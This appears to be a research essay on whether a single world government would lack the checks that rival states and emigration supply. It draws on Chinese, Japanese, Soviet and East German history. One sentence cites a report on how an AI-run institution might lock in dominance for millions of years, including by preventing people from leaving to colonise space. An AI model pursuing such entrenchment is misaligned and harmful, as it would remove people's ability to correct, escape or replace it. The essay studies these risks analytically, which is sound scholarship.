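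Some of what historians credit to political division may be due to geography, because mountains and soil affect trade, towns and warfare as well as the size of states. In *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis*, Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues simulated the growth of states on a detailed map of Eurasia. They found that topography alone was enough to produce a divided Europe and a united China, though it was not necessary. The location of good farmland also mattered.

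Ko and colleagues report that in 1750 European states collected an average of 58 grams of silver per person in tax, while China collected 11.8. These amounts were 27 per cent and 6 per cent of the price of a bare subsistence. The figures go against the common assumption that competition between governments keeps taxes low. Adam Smith, for example, expected people with movable wealth to be taxed lightly. But Europe's dozens of states each had to pay for an army, while China needed only one. Dincecco and Wang add that people consent to higher taxes when they have a say in how the money is spent, which fits the very high revenues of England and the Dutch Republic.

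Fear of revolt also seems to have kept Chinese taxes down. An emperor couldn't supervise tax collectors a thousand miles away, and their extortion might start a rebellion, so he may have preferred to ask for little. Ma (2011), in *Rock, Scissors, Paper*, likewise traces low taxes and stable dynasties to monopoly rule, long time horizons and the empire's size. If this is right, emperors without equals did face a check from inside the empire. It depended on their inability to monitor their own officials, a limit that a world government with better surveillance could overcome.

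Historians disagree about which system served people better. Rosenthal and Wong (2011), in *Before and Beyond Divergence*, credit China's politics for its early prosperity and blame Europe's politics for its difficulties after the fall of Rome. Ko and colleagues take a middle position. Their model predicts that a unified empire will grow faster in peacetime but suffer more when its defences fail, and rough population estimates support this. China lost about 30 million people, a third of its population, between 1223 and 1292, during the Mongol invasions. Before 1750, five wars in China killed more than five million people each, compared with two in Europe, where the collapse of one kingdom usually left its neighbours intact.

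The same article shows that China regularly faced enemies from outside. Ko and colleagues recorded, for each decade from 220 BCE to 1839, whether a single regime ruled China and how often steppe nomads attacked. One regime ruled in 59 per cent of the decades, and nomads attacked about 2.5 times per decade. In the statistical analysis, which covers 203 decades, an extra attack was associated with slightly less unity in the same decade but more in the next. In the long run, each additional attack per decade raised the probability of unity by 6.3 to 8.3 percentage points. The pattern held after controlling for droughts, floods and temperature.

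They explain it by the direction of the threat. A severe danger from one side favours a single large state with the resources to meet it, while smaller dangers from several sides favour several states, each guarding its own frontier. China's unity was therefore partly a response to nomadic outsiders. A singleton would face no such threat, which is a reason to think that the loss of outsiders could weaken a world order as well as protect it. But in a model by David Levine and Salvatore Modica, which Ko and colleagues cite, strong outsiders make a single dominant empire less likely, so theory doesn't settle the point.

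### Tokugawa Japan and the gun

Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns came closer than Rome or China to having neither foreign enemies nor emigrants. Portuguese traders had brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, during the civil wars, and within a few decades Japanese smiths were making them in huge numbers. Tokugawa Ieyasu won the last great round of those wars in 1600. In the 1630s his grandson's government forbade Japanese people to go abroad, on pain of death, and restricted European trade to the Dutch at Nagasaki. It also made the regional lords spend much of their time in the capital, Edo, and leave their wives and heirs there as hostages.

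Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) made Japan's turn away from firearms famous. With nobody left to fight, the shoguns required gunsmiths to be licensed and ordered fewer guns, and the samurai went back to the sword. In July 1853 four American warships under Commodore Matthew Perry entered Edo Bay. The shogunate hurriedly built shore batteries and lifted its old ban on large ships the same year. By 1868 an alliance of domains, some of them armed with Western rifles, had overthrown the shogunate.

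Historians of Japan have objected to much of this. David Howell, in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009), describes a countryside full of guns, which farmers used against boar and deer. The domains kept their arsenals, and gunnery schools went on teaching. So the Japanese kept the gun but more or less stopped improving it. The reversal also began before Perry arrived. News of Britain's victory over China in the First Opium War alarmed officials, the gunnery expert Takashima Shūhan demonstrated Western methods near Edo in 1841, and the domain of Saga had built a furnace for casting iron cannon by 1850.

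The corrected story still supports the idea that rulers modernise their armies because of rivals, as in the model by Acemoglu and Robinson. It also shows that rulers can respond to an outside benchmark, since a war in another country was enough to start the change. We can't tell from it how long the shogunate would have lasted if no outsiders had come. The regime survived for more than 260 years, and its fall began when outsiders arrived, a threat that a world government would never face.

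### How long rulers and empires last

If foreign rivals shorten reigns, rulers without equals should stay in power longer. Blaydes and Chaney (2013), in *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise*, compared the reigns of Christian kings in Western Europe with those of Muslim sultans. Reigns were about equally long in the eighth century, but afterward the kings increasingly outlasted the sultans. They propose a domestic explanation. European kings relied on local lords for soldiers and had to share power with them, which increased stability. Sultans imported slave soldiers (mamluks) and had less need to bargain with local notables. Both regions contained many competing states for most of this time, so the presence of rivals alone can't explain the gap.

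In Broadstreet's *The Rise of the Stationary Bandit*, Yuhua Wang adds China to the comparison. Chinese emperors had no parliaments and few equals, and they ruled about as long as European monarchs. After the seventeenth century, an emperor's chance of being deposed was below 30 per cent. For European monarchs it stayed around 30 per cent until the nineteenth century, and for Muslim rulers it came close to 60 per cent in the eighteenth.

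Wang puts much of this down to heirs. Emperors had seven sons on average and could pick the ablest, while the Church's rules on marriage left many European kings without a son. Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell studied 961 monarchs in 42 European states and found that fewer lost their thrones where the eldest son inherited, since he could expect the throne if he waited. Huang and Yang emphasise the civil service examinations, which filled the government with men who owed their positions to the throne. Emperors became markedly safer as the examinations spread between the seventh and tenth centuries, mainly because elites fought each other less. Later records of 12,752 candidates suggest that family wealth counted against a man at the highest level.

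These explanations have little to do with foreigners. A singleton would still have to manage succession and ambitious officials, and imperial China shows that an autocracy can get much better at both without a parliament.

Researchers have studied how long states last as well as rulers. Samuel Arbesman, in *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011), found that 41 ancient empires lasted about 220 years on average. Their lifespans fitted a model in which a surviving empire's risk of ending in any given year did not depend on its age. Marten Scheffer and colleagues (2023) studied more than 300 premodern states and found that this risk rose over about a state's first two centuries and then levelled off.

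Given Arbesman's average lifespan, an empire has roughly a 1 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years. If foreign conquest accounted for half the yearly risk of falling, removing it would raise that chance to about 10 per cent. The half is a guess, and the historical record can't easily improve on it, because most empires fell for several reasons. The western Roman Empire fell to invaders after generations of civil war, and rebels took Beijing from the Ming in 1644, shortly before the Manchus captured it.

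### Land that people cannot leave

The anthropologist Robert Carneiro thought that states arose because defeated people could not move away. In *A Theory of the Origin of the State* (1970), he compared the Amazon basin with the valleys of coastal Peru. Villages fought one another in both places, but in the Amazon the losers could leave and clear another patch of forest. In Peru, desert, mountains and sea enclosed the farmland, so once the valleys had filled up, the losers had to stay and pay tribute. Victorious villages grew into chiefdoms, then kingdoms, and eventually an empire.

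Some early states, such as those of the lowland Maya, arose in places without natural barriers to leaving. Carneiro accounted for this by adding that crowded neighbours can confine people as effectively as a desert can. This addition makes his theory harder to refute, but it usefully corrects Gibbon, since other societies offer a way out only if they have room for newcomers and are willing to take them. If every state turned refugees away, a world of many states would give people little more chance of escape than an empire would.

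Luke Kemp, who studies the collapse of societies, takes up the idea in *Goliath's Curse* (2025). His Goliaths are societies in which a few people dominate the rest by the threat of violence. He thinks they grow where rulers can seize and store food such as grain, a minority can monopolise weapons, and people live on "caged land" that they can't easily leave. Egypt, a strip of fertile ground between deserts, is a standard example of such land. Drawing on the histories of more than 400 societies, Kemp argues that domination isn't permanent even on caged land, because inequality and quarrels within the elite weaken Goliaths until some shock brings them down. He thinks ordinary people were often better off afterwards.

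When earlier states collapsed, people could scatter and live by farming or herding elsewhere. Kemp fears the collapse of today's globally connected society because people would have nowhere to go and weapons are far more destructive. Like those who fear a singleton, he thinks a world with nowhere to escape to would be dangerous, but he expects it to break down, whereas they expect it to last.

Empty land within reach was enough to protect Carneiro's Amazonians, even without a rival state. The nearest equivalent for people under a world government would be space. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) considers how an institution run by AI might keep its dominance for millions of years. It includes among the institution's tasks preventing anyone from leaving to colonise uninhabited parts of space.

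## The Soviet Union under pressure from the West

The Soviet Union lasted from 1922 to 1991, and for its last four decades its main rivals were richer, freer and armed with nuclear weapons. It is the best-documented case of a closed state under outside pressure, because its leaders left transcripts, diaries and memoirs that historians can compare with economic data. No foreign army defeated it, so any effect the West had on its collapse must have come through what its leaders could afford and what they believed.

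### The burden of keeping up

Nobody knows exactly how much the Soviet Union spent on defence, because planners set the prices of weapons and the published budget hid most of the spending. In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, announced a figure nearly four times the published one. The CIA put defence spending at 15 per cent of national output in 1980. Clifford Gaddy got 20 per cent by counting defence-sector workers. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, accept this range of 15 to 20 per cent for the early 1980s, which was at least four times the American share.

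These two political scientists argue that the cost of competing with the West pushed Soviet leaders to retreat abroad and open up their economy. Soviet growth had been slowing since 1960, and it dropped sharply in the mid-1970s. In the decade before Gorbachev took office in 1985, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster than the Soviet one. Falling behind like this was a serious problem for a challenger, especially one so far from catching up. By a CIA estimate that many economists consider too generous, Soviet output peaked relative to American output in 1970, at 57 per cent. Moscow was also spending about 2 per cent of its output on foreign aid and subsidising its allies in Eastern Europe.

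The Soviet Union's lag in computing made the problem worse. In 1987 it produced 51,000 personal computers, while the United States produced almost 8.7 million. Soviet generals worried about what American weapons could do with the new electronics, and some asked for a crash programme like the one that had built the Soviet missile force in the 1950s. But the economy had been growing fast then. Western companies had also begun to share the cost of research and spread production across many countries, while the Soviet bloc had to develop nearly everything itself.

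Gorbachev's first five-year plan raised military spending, and at first he tried to win the war in Afghanistan by escalating it. He expected faster growth to pay for this. In October 1986 he told the Politburo, the party's top committee, that the country would lose another round of the arms race "because we are already at the limit of our capabilities". By 1988 growth had clearly not recovered, and in December he announced that he would cut the army by half a million men. The Politburo considered publishing the true defence burden to win support for the cuts. Gorbachev refused because people who knew the real figure would think the cuts absurdly small.

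Other scholars give more credit to the ideas of Gorbachev and his reforming advisers. Brooks and Wohlforth test this by looking at officials who disliked those ideas. If the economic pressure mattered only to people who already thought like reformers, hardliners should have fought the retreat. Most put up little resistance, and several later said that the country couldn't bear the cost, including Marshal Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister, who joined the failed coup against Gorbachev in 1991. English replied in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End* that Brooks and Wohlforth still gave too little weight to the reformers. The test also relies heavily on testimony from after the collapse, when the hardliners had good reason to say that they had had no choice.

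### How little Star Wars changed

In one popular account, the Soviet Union bankrupted itself trying to match a single American programme, or gave up when it realised that it couldn't. President Ronald Reagan announced the programme in March 1983, to research defences that could shoot down Soviet missiles, partly from space. It was officially called the Strategic Defense Initiative, and its critics called it Star Wars.

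Podvig, in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War*, checked this against the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry to the party's Central Committee. In July 1985 the leadership approved two huge packages of research on missile defence and anti-satellite weapons. But many of the projects predated Reagan's speech, and the defence ministries had added almost the entire Soviet space programme to the packages, probably to protect its funding. Most of the projects never got beyond paper.

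A commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that the Americans were unlikely to deploy even prototype beam weapons before about 2000. By 1987 Soviet engineers had also worked out fairly cheap ways to defeat Star Wars, the planned American missile defence. A missile could rotate so that a laser would not heat one spot for long, or burn its fuel faster so that it was vulnerable for less time. Once Soviet leaders knew about these options, they felt safe enough to stop insisting on limits to the American programme. Podvig found no evidence that Star Wars added substantially to the Soviet defence burden, and concluded that it made arms control harder.

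One of the Soviet projects was Skif, an orbiting laser meant to destroy satellites. The government sped it up in 1985 and ordered a mock-up for an early test flight. By 1987 Gorbachev was campaigning against weapons in space, so officials cancelled the onboard experiments that resembled weapons tests. The Politburo approved the launch at the last moment, but a software error kept the spacecraft from reaching orbit, which spared Gorbachev some embarrassment.

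Podvig's findings are compatible with Brooks and Wohlforth's argument, which blames the total cost of the rivalry and hardly depends on any one weapon. Podvig adds that moving resources from military to civilian use became a prominent topic only in about 1988, when Brooks and Wohlforth also see the decisive turn. But his findings weaken the simple view that military competition forces reform. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a dangerous neighbour makes a ruler accept changes he would otherwise block. When Soviet leaders faced a specific new threat, however, they first approved more weapons research, and the threat strengthened the officials who benefited from the arms race. Reform came only after the country had fallen behind for years and an attempt to catch up had failed.

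### From retreat to collapse

Brooks and Wohlforth try to explain why the Soviet Union changed its foreign policy, and say explicitly that they are not explaining why it broke up. A government can give up an expensive empire and stay in power at home. The conservative planners and the free-market liberals who opposed Gorbachev's economic policy both wanted to cut the cost of empire more than he did. So another leader might well have retreated from the empire too, but would not have had to relax censorship or hold contested elections, as Gorbachev did. China's leaders opened their economy without doing either, and in June 1989 they sent the army against protesters in Beijing.

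Western pressure may explain why Gorbachev started to reform the economy, but not why he did it so badly. The worst economic trouble came after the reforms started. The budget deficit grew from 2.4 per cent of output in 1986 to 8.8 per cent in 1988 and 14 per cent in 1990. The price of oil, the country's most valuable export, more than halved in 1986, and Gorbachev's campaign against alcohol reduced the revenue from one of the government's main taxes. His reforms also let factories raise wages while the shops stayed empty.

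Bryan Caplan (2010) argues that the Soviet Union could have survived even this crisis, and that it fell because Gorbachev's generation "just weren't evil enough to retain power". He says Stalin would have saved the regime by murdering a few million people, starting with active dissidents and working up to anyone who had ever visited the West.

Gorbachev's government did sometimes use force, but it never kept up the killing for long. Soviet troops killed about 20 people in Tbilisi in 1989, well over 100 in Baku in 1990 and 14 in Vilnius in 1991. In August 1991 hardliners sent tanks into Moscow to reverse the reforms, but they gave up after three days, during which three people died. Wohlforth explains such restraint less by moral scruples than by cost. Soviet leaders had already been reluctant to use force against Poland in 1980–81 because of the expense, and by 1989 they had much less money.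 But cost explains the restraint abroad better than the surrender in Moscow, because invading Poland could have brought Western sanctions, while shooting protesters at home would have cost little.

The Soviet Union also contained many nations, some of which had been independent within living memory. Gorbachev warned that ethnic tension could endanger "the destiny and integrity of our state" (quoted in Katz, *The Decline of Soviet Power*). Estonia's parliament declared its laws superior to Soviet ones in November 1988, months before Poland had a non-communist prime minister and a year before the Berlin Wall opened. This contradicts Caplan's claim, in Bet On It's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 2*, that there was little sign of resistance in the Baltic republics until Gorbachev let the Eastern European allies go. In December 1991 more than 90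 per cent of Ukrainian voters chose independence, and the union dissolved later that month.

A singleton would govern every nation on Earth, so it might face this problem on a larger scale. Its nations would have no foreign governments to recognise their independence or protect them. But the republics that left the Soviet Union relied more on the weakness of the central government than on foreign help. George Bush, the American president, had warned Ukrainians against "suicidal nationalism" months before they voted for independence.

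### Caplan's succession dilemma

In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), Caplan offers a theory of why the Soviet regime ended up with leaders who wouldn't kill for it. He describes totalitarian governments as ones that try to remake human nature, turning selfish people into willing servants of their rulers. People resist this, so the project requires massive terror, far more than rulers need just to stay in power.

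The founders of such regimes are usually fanatics, but their successors may be less committed. A regime can keep ordinary people ignorant of the outside world, but its diplomats, spies, scientists and senior officials have to study its rivals. They learn that people in freer countries live better, and future leaders come from this group. Caplan therefore argues that the regime must either let its future leaders become demoralised or isolate them and fall behind its rivals.

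A world government would not face this dilemma, since it would have no rivals to study or keep up with. In his earlier post for Econlib, Caplan concludes that the great political danger is "movement in the direction of world government" and that the great technological danger is anything that helps to solve the problem of succession.

Some Soviet careers fit the theory well. Alexander Yakovlev, the reformer closest to Gorbachev, studied at Columbia University in the late 1950s and was later ambassador to Canada for ten years. Gorbachev toured Canadian farms with him in 1983, and they talked frankly about what was wrong in the Soviet Union. Brooks and Wohlforth report that every reformer's memoir describes how Western living standards or military technology came as a revelation.

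Exposure to the West didn't always win officials over. Yakovlev returned from New York a critic of the United States and published harsh books about it for years. Vladimir Kryuchkov ran Soviet foreign intelligence from 1974 to 1988, so few people in Moscow can have known more about the West, yet he led the coup of August 1991. Kim Jong Un reportedly went to school in Switzerland before he inherited power in North Korea, and he has kept its system largely intact. We can't judge from memoirs how common such people are, because officials who were unmoved by the West had little reason to write about it.

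Caplan has since suggested a second reason why successors soften, in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*. He writes that revolutions bring bloodthirsty true believers to power, while a stable regime attracts "slightly squeamish risk-averse opportunists", who vastly outnumber the believers after two generations. On this account, Gorbachev did not realise how dangerous his reforms were until only mass murder could have saved the regime, and he was too squeamish for that. A reader in the same exchange adds that dictators get rid of anyone nearly as ruthless as themselves, so nobody equally brutal is left to replace them.

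This second explanation doesn't depend on other countries. If it is right, a world dictatorship would also fill up with opportunists after a few decades, and its leaders would become less willing to kill. But an opportunist who is reluctant to kill still needs a reason to change anything, and Gorbachev had one because his country was losing its contest with the West. The same man at the head of a world government might have noticed the shortages, the drunkenness and the falling life expectancy without seeing any sign that another system could do better. He would probably have been a milder ruler than Stalin, but it is less clear that he would have taken the risks that ended the regime.

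### Stolen technology

The Soviet bloc also depended on the West for things it couldn't produce well itself. From the late 1940s, Western governments restricted exports of advanced technology to communist countries, whose governments responded by stealing it. East Germany was especially good at this because its agents spoke the same language as its rich neighbour, West Germany, and could pass as West Germans.

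Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, measured what East Germany gained from industrial espionage. They used a database from the foreign intelligence branch of the Stasi, the East German security ministry. The database survived the end of the regime by luck, and it lists 189,725 pieces of information that informants supplied between 1970 and 1989, with dates, code names and keywords. They used the keywords to match each item to an industry, then compared the flow of stolen information into each industry with later changes in that industry's productivity gap between West and East Germany. Productivity here means output for a given amount of labour and capital.

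The productivity gap between West and East Germany narrowed more, or widened less, in industries that received more information from espionage. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without espionage, East German productivity as a share of West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. If the true share was 40 per cent, for example, it would have been about 35 per cent without the spies. In an earlier version of the study (2017), they found a smaller overall effect, which they called noticeable but modest. Even in that version, the effect in electronics was large. The gap in that industry was 416 per cent in 1989, and they calculated that it would have been 562 per cent without espionage.

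The Stasi might have targeted industries that were about to improve anyway. To check this, Glitz and Meyersson counted only information from informants already in place at the start of the period, and in another test they used the sudden loss of informants. Both methods gave somewhat larger effects than the original method. They also found that the stolen information had no effect on the productivity gap between West Germany and other rich countries, as we would expect if the benefit came from espionage.

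Most of the gain came from a few valuable items, and the industries that gained most were those already close to West German standards. Factories can't make much use of a design they lack the machines to build. Espionage also displaced some of East Germany's own research. The historian Kristie Macrakis considers the programme a failure because good science needs openness and stolen secrets have to stay secret. Glitz and Meyersson grant that it harmed domestic research but think the benefits outweighed the harm.

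So the West helped to sustain the East German economy while also making it look bad. A closed and badly run world government would have nobody to steal discoveries from. It would have to make its own, and a regime that punishes independent thought may be poor at that.

### Borrowed prices

The Soviet bloc took its trade prices from the West too. The Soviet Union and its allies traded with one another through Comecon, founded in 1949, and needed to decide how many Polish ships or Hungarian buses a trainload of Soviet oil was worth. They couldn't work this out from their own prices, because officials in each country set those differently, to suit the plan, instead of letting them rise as they would in a market when buyers wanted more of something than sellers could supply.

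At a meeting in Bucharest in 1958, the members of Comecon agreed to base their trade prices on capitalist world market prices. They averaged those prices over several past years to smooth out what they regarded as capitalist speculation, then held the resulting prices steady for years at a time. After the oil shock of 1973, the Soviet Union insisted on updating prices every year, and they were then usually based on the average of the previous five years.

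Suppose the world price of oil had been 10 for many years, then jumped to 30 and stayed there. Under the five-year rule, Comecon's price would be 14 after one year and 18 after two, and it would reach 30 only after five. Until then, buyers would pay less than the world price. This is roughly what happened in the 1970s, and it is one reason Eastern Europe became so expensive for Moscow. When the world price collapsed in 1986, the same rule left the allies paying more than the market price.

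The rule worked much better for oil than for machinery. Soviet crude was similar to other countries' crude, but a Bulgarian computer had no exact Western equivalent, so negotiators argued over which foreign model to compare it with and how much to deduct for its faults. According to Brooks and Wohlforth, the goods the allies sent to Moscow fell further behind world standards over time, and most were worse than what the Soviet Union could have bought elsewhere for its oil and raw materials.

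In 1920 the economist Ludwig von Mises argued that planners without markets for land, machines and materials could not tell whether they were using these resources well. The Soviet economy still functioned for decades, partly because its planners could look at prices abroad. A single world order would have no foreign prices to consult, but this would be a problem only if it planned everything centrally, since markets would generate prices of their own.

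### The uses of an enemy

Foreign rivals also gave Soviet rulers a reason to oppress people. In 1931 Stalin told factory managers that the country was fifty or a hundred years behind the advanced countries and had ten years to catch up or be crushed. He used this threat to defend rapid industrialisation, which he funded partly with grain taken from the peasants, and millions of people starved in 1932 and 1933. In 1937 and 1938 his secret police shot about 111,000 people in an operation against supposed Polish spies, most of them only for having a Polish name or relative. East Germany's government later justified the Berlin Wall as an "anti-fascist protection rampart".

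The danger was real enough to make such claims believable. Germany invaded in 1941, and about 27 million Soviet people died in the war that followed. Later leaders could justify censorship, closed cities and a huge secret police by pointing to a hostile alliance with nuclear weapons. The secrecy also made the Soviet system less efficient in many ways, according to archival work by the economic historian Mark Harrison, cited by Glitz and Meyersson. Valery Boldin, Gorbachev's chief of staff, complained that most of the country's electronics went to a defence sector closed to everyone else.

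A reader of Caplan's Econlib post objected to his fear of world government, arguing that a would-be despot needs an external enemy as an excuse for acquiring extraordinary powers, and that a world government would have none. This is a fair point, and it is the best reason in the Soviet record to think that the loss of rivals might make a regime less cruel. But the killing fell sharply after Stalin died in 1953, while the nuclear danger was still growing, so the cruelty seems to have depended more on the ruler than on the enemy. A world government could also find other excuses, such as accusing its critics of wanting to break up the world state and bring back war between nations, and people who remembered such wars might believe it.

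### Other regimes under the same pressure

Several communist governments faced the same Western rivals and survived. North Korea and Cuba lost their Soviet subsidies around 1991 and became desperately poor, but the ruling party kept power in both countries, even after a famine killed hundreds of thousands of people in North Korea. China's leaders saw that neighbouring countries were richer, so they copied parts of those countries' economies while keeping one-party rule. Outside pressure therefore doesn't reliably bring down a regime or make it freer.

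The Soviet record supports the weaker claim that outside pressure can matter. Soviet leaders discussed their decline relative to the West in private for years before they acted, and they changed course when they could no longer afford to compete. Historians can't tell from this one case how much that pressure contributed to the collapse, because slow growth, low oil prices, national movements and an unusual leader all came together within a few years.

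Without rivals, the same regime could have spent elsewhere most of the 15 to 20 per cent of output that went to the military, and its slow growth would have looked less like failure. But it would have had to design its own electronics and work out itself what its oil was worth.

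## Emigration and political change in East Germany and elsewhere

Emigration can deprive a government of workers or rid it of opponents. A singleton would face neither effect, so it matters which has usually been larger. East Germany offers the best evidence because West Germany gave citizenship to every East German who arrived, and East German officials kept unusually full records of who tried to leave.

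In 1970 Hirschman thought that exit mostly weakens voice. He returned to the subject in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (1993), after East Germans had brought down their government by leaving and protesting at the same time.

### The open border and the Wall

The communists who set up East Germany in 1949 at first let people leave freely, partly to be rid of what they called fascist remnants. Michel, Miller and Peters (2023), in *How Authoritarian Governments Decide Who Emigrates*, estimate that the country lost 2.7 million people over the next dozen years, about 15 per cent of its 1949 population. Many were young and well educated. The government banned emigration in 1952 and sealed the border with West Germany, but people could still cross from East Berlin to West Berlin.

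This flight won concessions once. In June 1953 the Soviet leadership, alarmed that about 120,000 people had left in the first four months of the year, ordered the East German government to stop forcing farmers into collectives and to ease the pressure on churches and small businesses. But the government kept a recent increase in factory work quotas, and on 17 June workers revolted in hundreds of towns. Soviet troops put the revolt down with tanks. People kept leaving, and planners warned that the losses endangered industry. The government found it easier to stop emigration than to govern well enough that people would stay, and in August 1961 it built a wall around West Berlin.

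East Germany was mostly quiet during the Wall years, which should have been its most rebellious if blocked exit made people readier to organise, as Schoppa expects. The two great revolts came in 1953 and 1989, when people could leave. This doesn't refute Schoppa, because the memory of Soviet tanks would have discouraged protest whether or not the border was open, and some people could still get out despite the Wall. Poles had less chance of leaving than East Germans and rebelled more often, as Hirschman's original theory would predict. But Gehlbach points out that protest was also riskier in East Germany, which stood on the front line of the Cold War and had no institution like Poland's Catholic Church to shelter dissidents.

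### Releasing opponents

Legal emigration continued after the Wall went up. From 1962 to 1988 the government let out an average of 25,000 people a year, more than five times as many as escaped. At first it mainly released pensioners and the sick, who cost it money. In the 1970s it began to release its opponents too. A secret order of 1977 allowed officials to approve applications from hostile citizens who might endanger security, after weighing whether their motives were genuine and whether attempts to discipline them had worked. Erich Mielke, the head of the Stasi, told his colleagues that he had "to think economically for our country" and asked why political prisoners should sit in jail eating the state's food when they could leave.

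The government controlled this safety valve, but letting troublemakers leave gave people who wanted to leave a reason to make trouble. Michel and colleagues argue that the government dealt with this by making applicants suffer first. Officials nearly always pressed applicants to withdraw, sometimes by offering a better job or home, and one family dropped its application as soon as it got a new place to live. Those who persisted might lose their jobs, face interrogation or go to prison. Among applicants identified in the files as opponents, the successful ones waited an average of 2.7 years. By then the government could be fairly sure that it was losing only people it could not deter with offers or threats.

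To test this, the three political scientists drew a random sample of 540 application files from a civilian archive in East Berlin. The files ran to more than 20,000 pages, and all had been open at some point in the 1980s. Research assistants recorded what the officials did and whether each applicant had actively opposed the government, for example by protesting, joining a dissident group or contacting a Western politician.

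Officials approved 29 per cent of first applications to emigrate. Active opposition raised the chance of approval by about 12 percentage points, a relative increase of roughly half, and the most threatening kinds raised it by 20 points. Active opposition also raised the chance of surveillance or imprisonment by 15.5 points. The effect of opposition on approval was nearly three times as large for people on their fourth or later application as for first-time applicants. Pensioners had about a 60 per cent chance of approval, compared with 25 per cent for everyone else. Professionals were less than half as likely to be approved as the unemployed, and one official refused to release medical staff because patients would suffer.

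The files can't show who was a dissident by conviction. Some applicants probably quit their jobs or wrote to Western politicians because they had heard that this helped get applications approved. The results are still evidence of how officials behaved, but some of the opponents they got rid of may have caused trouble because the policy rewarded it.

Opposition groups suffered from the departures because they kept losing members and those who remained hardly knew one another. Places that lost more people during the 1980s also tended to have less protest in 1989, according to research that Michel and colleagues cite. Keeping opponents in prison might have been worse for the government, though. Steinert and Dworschak (2022), in *Political Imprisonment and Protest Mobilization*, argue from regional East German data for 1984 to 1989 that jailing opponents made protest easier, because dissidents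 met one another in prison and came out with the standing to lead.

A world government could not send its opponents abroad, so it would have to tolerate them, buy them off, imprison them or kill them. Losing the option of exile might not weaken it much, because it could be more brutal than a government with foreign rivals. East Germany's leaders were reluctant to fill their prisons partly because they cared about their reputation in the West, and a world government would have no foreign opinion to consider.

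### The exit wave of 1984

In 1983 East Germany was close to bankruptcy because Western banks had stopped lending to the Soviet bloc. West Germany arranged two loans of a billion marks each and asked for easier travel and emigration in return. The Soviet Union, which wanted an arms agreement with the West, pressed East Germany to accept new international commitments on reuniting families. So in September the East German government gave anyone with family abroad the right to apply to leave. Many East Germans had at least a distant relative in the West, and first-time applications rose from about 10,300 a year to 57,600 in 1984. Over two years, 65,200 more people left than would have at the old rate.

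Officials hoped to solve the problem for good by releasing a large number of "enemies, criminal elements, and other incorrigibles" at once. In *A Little Lift in the Iron Curtain*, the political scientist Hans Lueders used East Germany's crime records to test whether this worked. He compared the change in crime after the 1984 wave in counties that lost many people with the change in counties that lost few, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose illegal border crossings rose from 10 to 40 a year in a county with high emigration and from 10 to 20 in one with low emigration. The increase of 10 in the second county shows what was happening anyway, so the method attributes the other 20 in the first to emigration. The method works only if the two counties would otherwise have changed in the same way. Lueders found that crime in the two groups of counties had mostly moved together before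 1984.

At first the policy seemed to succeed. In 1985 border offences fell by about 15 per cent and other political crimes by about 13 per cent in counties with high emigration, relative to the others. But from 1987 border offences rose sharply. Over all the years after the wave, they increased by more than 200 per cent in counties with high emigration, relative to the others. Petitions about exit visas rose by about half. Nationwide, the police recorded about 5,000 people a year for attempted illegal crossings before the wave and more than 13,200 a year afterwards. According to an internal government report, "every permitted exit generates, as a rule, one or two new applicants".

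Lueders gives two reasons why emigration led to more emigration. Each person who left became a contact in the West who could send advice and give someone else grounds to apply. Neighbours also learned that defying the authorities was a good way to get a visa. Stricter policing probably doesn't explain the rise in arrests, because successful escapes also rose, from about 800 to 2,300 a year according to East German figures.

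Some of the apparent benefit to the government may not have been real. Ordinary crime fell by about 9 per cent in counties with high emigration, but the fall disappears when Lueders measures crime per head, so there may just have been fewer people left to commit crimes. Border offences are also an odd measure of opposition. East German law treated them as political, but someone who crosses the border to join a cousin in Hamburg is not trying to change the East German government. The demand for exit clearly grew after 1984, but it is harder to tell from these records whether the demand for reform grew too.

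### Western jobs and East German prisons

People's wish to leave also depended on how well they could expect to live in West Germany. In *Economic Opportunities, Emigration and Exit Prisoners*, Horz and Marbach (2020) rebuilt a secret East German database of prisoners to study "exit prisoners", people arrested for trying to cross the border illegally. Western job prospects changed differently for different occupations, so they could check, for example, whether more electricians ended up in prison when prospects improved for electricians but not for bakers. They found that better opportunities in the West led to more exit prisoners.

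The *Supplementary Materials* use a formal model to explain why. Better opportunities abroad lead more people to try to leave, and the government responds by guarding the border more closely. Suppose 20 people try to leave and the guards catch half, so 10 go to prison and 10 escape. If wages rise in the West, 30 people might try, and tighter controls might catch 70 per cent of them. Then 21 would go to prison and 9 would escape. A more attractive outside world can therefore lead to more repression without helping more people to get away. The database doesn't record how the police caught each prisoner, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from extra attempts and how much from extra guards.

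The model assumes that the government would rather have a citizen in prison than abroad. That was probably true of a skilled electrician, but Mielke clearly preferred to have many dissidents abroad.

Much of East Germany's repression existed only because people had somewhere to flee. Michel and colleagues report that the government imprisoned about 110,000 people for political crimes between 1960 and 1989, an estimated 40 to 75 per cent of them on charges that included trying to emigrate. A world government would have no external border and so no reason to jail people for crossing one. It might still restrict movement between its regions, as the Soviet Union did with internal passports, but it wouldn't fear losing workers to another state.

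### Exodus and protest in 1989

Hungary, an ally of East Germany, began taking down its border fence with Austria in May 1989. On 11 September it let East Germans through, and tens of thousands left. Others, including many families, crowded into the West German embassies in Prague and Warsaw and refused to move until they could go west. Their protest was as public as a march. Mueller argues in *Escape from the GDR, 1961-1989* that leaving is often the only collective action open to ordinary people under governments like East Germany's.

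People in Leipzig demonstrated on thirteen Mondays in a row from 25 September. Some shouted "We want out", and others answered "We're staying here". Activists later told Hirschman that the second slogan could mean that they would stay although they didn't like it, or that the government would not get rid of them. About 70,000 people marched on 9 October, and the security forces let them pass. More than 300,000 marched on 6 November. Three days later, after a party spokesman wrongly announced that people could leave at once, crowds forced open the crossings in the Berlin Wall. Even that night, superiors told one commander to let the most aggressive people through and stamp their papers so that they could not come back.

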